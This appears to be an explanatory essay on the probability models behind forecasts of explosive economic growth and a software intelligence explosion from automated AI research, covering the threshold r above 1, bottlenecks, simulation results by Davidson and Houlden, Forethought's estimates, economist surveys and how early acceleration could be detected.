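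When only one parameter is uncertain, a table of the normal distribution gives the probability directly. Suppose, for illustration, that r has a median of 1.2 and that its logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4. About 90 per cent of values then lie between 0.6 and 2.3. On the log scale, the threshold r = 1 is 0.46 standard deviations below the median, so the chance that r is above 1 is about 68 per cent.

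### One model, three probabilities

People use the term "explosive growth" for several different events. One is r being above 1. Another is growth exceeding some level, often 30 per cent a year, by a certain date. A third is a single year bringing as much progress as several years did at the old pace.

All three can have different probabilities in the same model. Take an economy in which output is proportional to ideas, machines do all the research and β is 1. Its growth rate after t years is

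g(t) = g₀/(1 − (r − 1)g₀t)

where g₀ is the rate just after automation. Before automation the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, so at 6 per cent each year brings three years of progress at the old pace. The table uses the illustrative distribution for r.

| Growth just after automation | r is above 1 | Growth passes 30% within 50 years | Growth passes 6% within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 68% | 12% | 21% |
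| 4% | 68% | 33% | 53% |
| 8% | 68% | 51% | 100% |

If automation does not raise growth at first, r has to be above 1.93 for growth to reach 30 per cent within 50 years, so most economies that meet the condition for an explosion are still growing more slowly than that after 50 years. If automation immediately raises growth to 8 per cent, every run passes 6 per cent, including the third of runs in which growth then fades. Two forecasters who give 68 per cent and 12 per cent chances of explosive growth may therefore differ only in what they count as explosive growth.

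A literal singularity is a fourth event, and a fixed delay in putting better software to use rules it out for any r. Li and colleagues prove that this still holds when improvements arrive at random times. So there can be a 68 per cent chance that r is above 1 and still a zero chance of a singularity.

### What bottlenecks and correlation do to the 68 per cent

Suppose there is also a 50 per cent chance of a bottleneck that prevents an explosion regardless of the value of r. If the bottleneck is independent of r, the probability of an explosion halves to 34 per cent.

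Independence is a strong assumption, because an AI system with good judgement about which experiments to run might both raise r and get round a shortage of chips. If the chance of a bottleneck is 35 per cent when r is above 1 and 81 per cent when it is below, the overall chance of a bottleneck is still 50 per cent, and the probability of an explosion is 44 per cent.

The correlation could also run the other way. Counting only researchers gives a high estimate of r if the field's experiments also grew quickly, and a fixed stock of chips would then slow progress more. If the chance of a bottleneck is 65 per cent when r is above 1, the probability of an explosion falls to 24 per cent. If the correlation is unknown, the probability could be anywhere from 18 to 50 per cent, given the two original figures.

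The more conditions explosive growth requires, the more its estimated probability depends on whether those conditions are treated as independent. If six conditions each have an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is 26 per cent if they are independent, but 80 per cent if they all hold or fail together.

### Why the average date can be infinite

With fixed computing power, the singularity comes after a time of 1/((λ − β)g₀). This time goes to infinity as λ − β approaches zero. A distribution that gives reasonable weight to values of λ − β just above zero therefore includes some extremely late dates.

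If λ − β is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and software starts out growing at a rate of 1 a year, the median time to the singularity is two years. There is a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10 years and a 1 per cent chance that it takes more than 100. Waits of between 1 and 10 years add 2.3 years to the average. Waits of between 10 and 100 years are a tenth as likely but ten times as long, so they also add 2.3 years. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the average is infinite even though every run reaches a singularity.

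A simulation will still produce an average because it has finitely many runs, but that average tends to rise as one adds more runs. The median and the chance of a singularity by a given date don't have this problem.

In a more realistic case, Li and colleagues start from a published 90 per cent interval for r of 0.73 to 2.09 and fit a bell curve to the logarithm of r, which gives a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for a singularity is 17.3 months, with a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. Including the runs that never reach a singularity raises the median to about 27 months. Li and colleagues point out that these figures test the calculation but do not confirm the interval it starts from.

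### Three years of progress in one

The most detailed published simulation is in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). It begins when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's supply of chips stays fixed, and nobody slows the work for safety checks. Each run draws values for four uncertain parameters.

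| Parameter | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Power of research labour to which the speed of progress is proportional | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

As software improves, r falls steadily, reaching zero when software reaches its limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. If computing power is fixed, achieving three years of AI progress in one year therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

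They find a 57 per cent chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and an 18 per cent chance of at least ten. They advise readers to trust at most the first digit. To help show how much of this comes from AI improving AI, the middle column below gives the results if each run kept its initial speed until it reached the limit.

| Event | Constant speed | Davidson and Houlden's model |
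|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress within 1 year | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years of progress within 1 year | 10% | 18% |
| 3 years of progress within 4 months | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years of progress within 4 months | 0% | 12% |

The best-known result, 57 per cent, is almost what one would get without feedback. It depends mainly on the guess about the initial speed-up, which is based largely on rough calculations and surveys of a few AI researchers. The feedback loop matters much more for the four-month events, because they require progress to accelerate.

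The median for r also depends on several judgements. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, an estimate for computer vision. They raise it to 4 because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and because later stages of training add further gains. They then lower it to 3 because experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer develop methods for ever larger computers, and to 1.2 because easy ideas will run out before the simulation starts. In the model, the chance that r starts above 1 is 58 per cent. Without the last adjustment it would be 74 per cent, and with a median of 4 it would be 100 per cent.

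The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent when AI speeds up research gradually instead of all at once. This version starts earlier, so it assumes a higher r and more room for improvement. Allowing for the time it takes to train each new model barely changes the results.

The limit on software progress is the weakest input. In 40 per cent of runs, fewer than ten years of progress remain, so no speed-up could produce ten years of progress in one year. In a forum discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the paper's author agrees that the range for this parameter should be much wider, which would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

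### Judgements about three loops

In March 2025, Forethought put the probability at about 50 per cent for the software loop, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production, taking each loop by itself. These figures are judgements rather than simulation results, and they assume that people do nothing to slow progress. Forethought's estimate is about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and about 90 per cent for all three loops.

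If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would be strong enough alone would be 82.5 per cent for the first two loops and 96.5 per cent for all three. Forethought's figures are lower because it expects the loops to succeed or fail together. If extra intelligence were of little use in research, for example, all three would be weaker. But Forethought also says the loops' r values add up, so two loops could cross the threshold together when neither could alone. This raises the combined probability by an amount that Forethought does not calculate.

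The 65 per cent probability for chip technology evidently includes doubts about the model itself. Forethought estimates that r for that loop is about 4, before a final reduction because chips may be approaching physical limits. If uncertainty about r followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 4, a 65 per cent chance of r exceeding 1 would require a 90 per cent range from about 0.01 to 1,500. That range is implausibly wide, so uncertainty about r alone can't explain the figure.

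For chip production, Forethought relies on the older argument that growth accelerates once machines can replace all labour, which it credits to Erdil and Besiroglu and to a 2021 report by Davidson.

### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that Erdil and Besiroglu, after reviewing the arguments, gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100, provided somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Getting an unconditional probability requires multiplying by the chance that such AI is developed. If that chance were 80 per cent, the result would be 40 per cent, plus any chance of explosive growth without such AI.

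Karger and colleagues also ran their own survey, published in March 2026, which asked economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public about the American economy. The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5 per cent a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that economists gave a 47 per cent chance to moderate AI progress by 2030 and 14 per cent to rapid progress.

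The 14 per cent refers to a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost, and not to explosive growth itself. Even in that scenario, economists' median forecast was growth of only 3.5 per cent a year by 2050. In most of the models in earlier sections, growth would explode if machines actually did that much of the work. The survey described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it, so some economists may have expected slow adoption. Others may have expected weak links to hold back growth, as in Jones and Tonetti's slow projection.

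Medians also carry little information about extremes. An economist whose median forecast is 3.5 per cent growth could still see a one in ten chance of 30 per cent growth. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they expect very capable AI to have different economic effects, and much less because they expect AI to progress at different rates. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore leave most of this disagreement unresolved.

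### When improvements arrive at random

Even someone who knew every parameter exactly could not name the date of a singularity if luck affects when discoveries happen. In Li and colleagues' model of separate, randomly timed steps, each step multiplies A by 1 + h, and the average wait for the next one shrinks each time by the factor

q = (1 + h)^(−ε)

where ε is λ − β. If the first wait averages w months, the total time to the singularity averages w/(1 − q) months. Its standard deviation, as a fraction of that average, is

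√((1 − q)/(1 + q))

Randomness doesn't change the threshold. The singularity is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, even if the steps vary in size.

The next table uses the λ and β from Chan and colleagues' forecast and assumes that software initially improves at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. The last three columns show how much an observer would have to see to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way.

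| Each step multiplies software by | Average time to singularity | 90% range | Steps needed to detect acceleration | Average time until detection | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

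When progress consists of many small steps, lucky and unlucky waits mostly cancel out, so the date is easy to predict. When it consists of a few large steps, a single long wait can delay the singularity by years, but an early singularity also becomes more likely. The chance of a singularity within 12 months is 0.7 per cent if each step is a 10 per cent improvement and 20 per cent if each is tenfold. Nobody has measured how large the steps in AI research are.

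### How early could anyone tell?

Small steps also make acceleration much easier to detect. After 130 steps of 1 per cent, software is less than four times as good as at the start, whereas after nine doublings it is 512 times as good and research is already more than ten times as fast. An observer of the doublings would have waited 17 months to be confident that progress was accelerating, and by then the acceleration would have been nearly over.

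The number of steps an observer needs to see to detect acceleration depends on how much each step speeds up the next. The evidence for acceleration grows with the cube of the number of steps, because the waits between later steps differ more and more from what steady growth would predict. If each step speeds up research by half as much, the observer needs only about 1.6 times as many steps.

These are best cases, because Li and colleagues assume an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the initial rate and exactly how much acceleration to look for. An observer who didn't know the initial rate would probably need about 1.6 times as many steps, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of steps would be enough. Real observers see papers and product releases, and often learn only later which mattered.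 They may also have evidence that the model leaves out, such as a company's records of how it spends its research time.

Waiting narrows the range of likely dates in months, but not as a proportion of the time left. When each step is a doubling, the time left always averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90 per cent range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. A government that needs 12 months to prepare, and wants a 95 per cent chance of being ready, has to start while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. The doubling time in this example starts at 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late to have that chance.

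### Errors that more simulation cannot fix

Running a model ten thousand times instead of a hundred makes the estimated probability of explosive growth more precise, but it doesn't correct for badly chosen inputs or missing mechanisms.

People often mistake a calibration for a forecast. Calibrating a model means choosing values that match some data, or that make a clear example, and then seeing what follows. The six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues, for example, includes no probability that AI will take over all software research. Chan and colleagues likewise write that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less, but they don't say how likely that is.

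Even a real probability may hold only under such assumptions. Davidson and Houlden's 57 per cent assumes that AI takes over AI research, so someone who gives that an even chance of happening in the period of interest would get 28 per cent. The estimate also leaves out any decision to slow down. Li and colleagues calculate that a company could reduce the growth in their example to ordinary exponential growth by moving AI researchers to other work as they improved. It would have to move 47 per cent of them by the time software was ten times as good as at the start, and 85 per cent by the time it was a thousand times as good.

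Another error is to rely on a single model. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1 between researchers and experiments, so a shortage of experiments can never cap the speed of research in any of their runs. Results vary far more between models than between runs of one model. Karger and colleagues cite one economist who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and another whose model allows productivity to grow by more than 18 per cent a year. A forecaster therefore has to give each kind of model a weight. Someone who gave equal weight to Davidson and Houlden's model and a model with strict bottlenecks, and who thought the second gave a 5 per cent chance of three years of progress in one year, would arrive at a probability of 31 per cent.

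The third error is harder to see because it produces a reasonable-looking answer. Forethought quotes a range for software of 0.5 to 2 from its earlier report. On a logarithmic scale, 1 is the midpoint of that range, so if every part of it is equally likely, the chance of an explosion is 50 per cent. A range from 0.1 to 10 would give the same answer. When the median is not 1, widening the distribution around it moves the probability towards 50 per cent. In the example with a median of 1.2, the probability falls from 82 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 68 per cent with 0.4 and 59 per cent with 0.8.

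A probability near 50 per cent may therefore mean that strong evidence on both sides is balanced, or that there is hardly any evidence. One way to tell which is to vary the median across the range of informed opinion and see how much the probability changes. With the standard deviation held at 0.4, raising the median from 0.8 to 1.6 raises the probability from 29 to 88 per cent.
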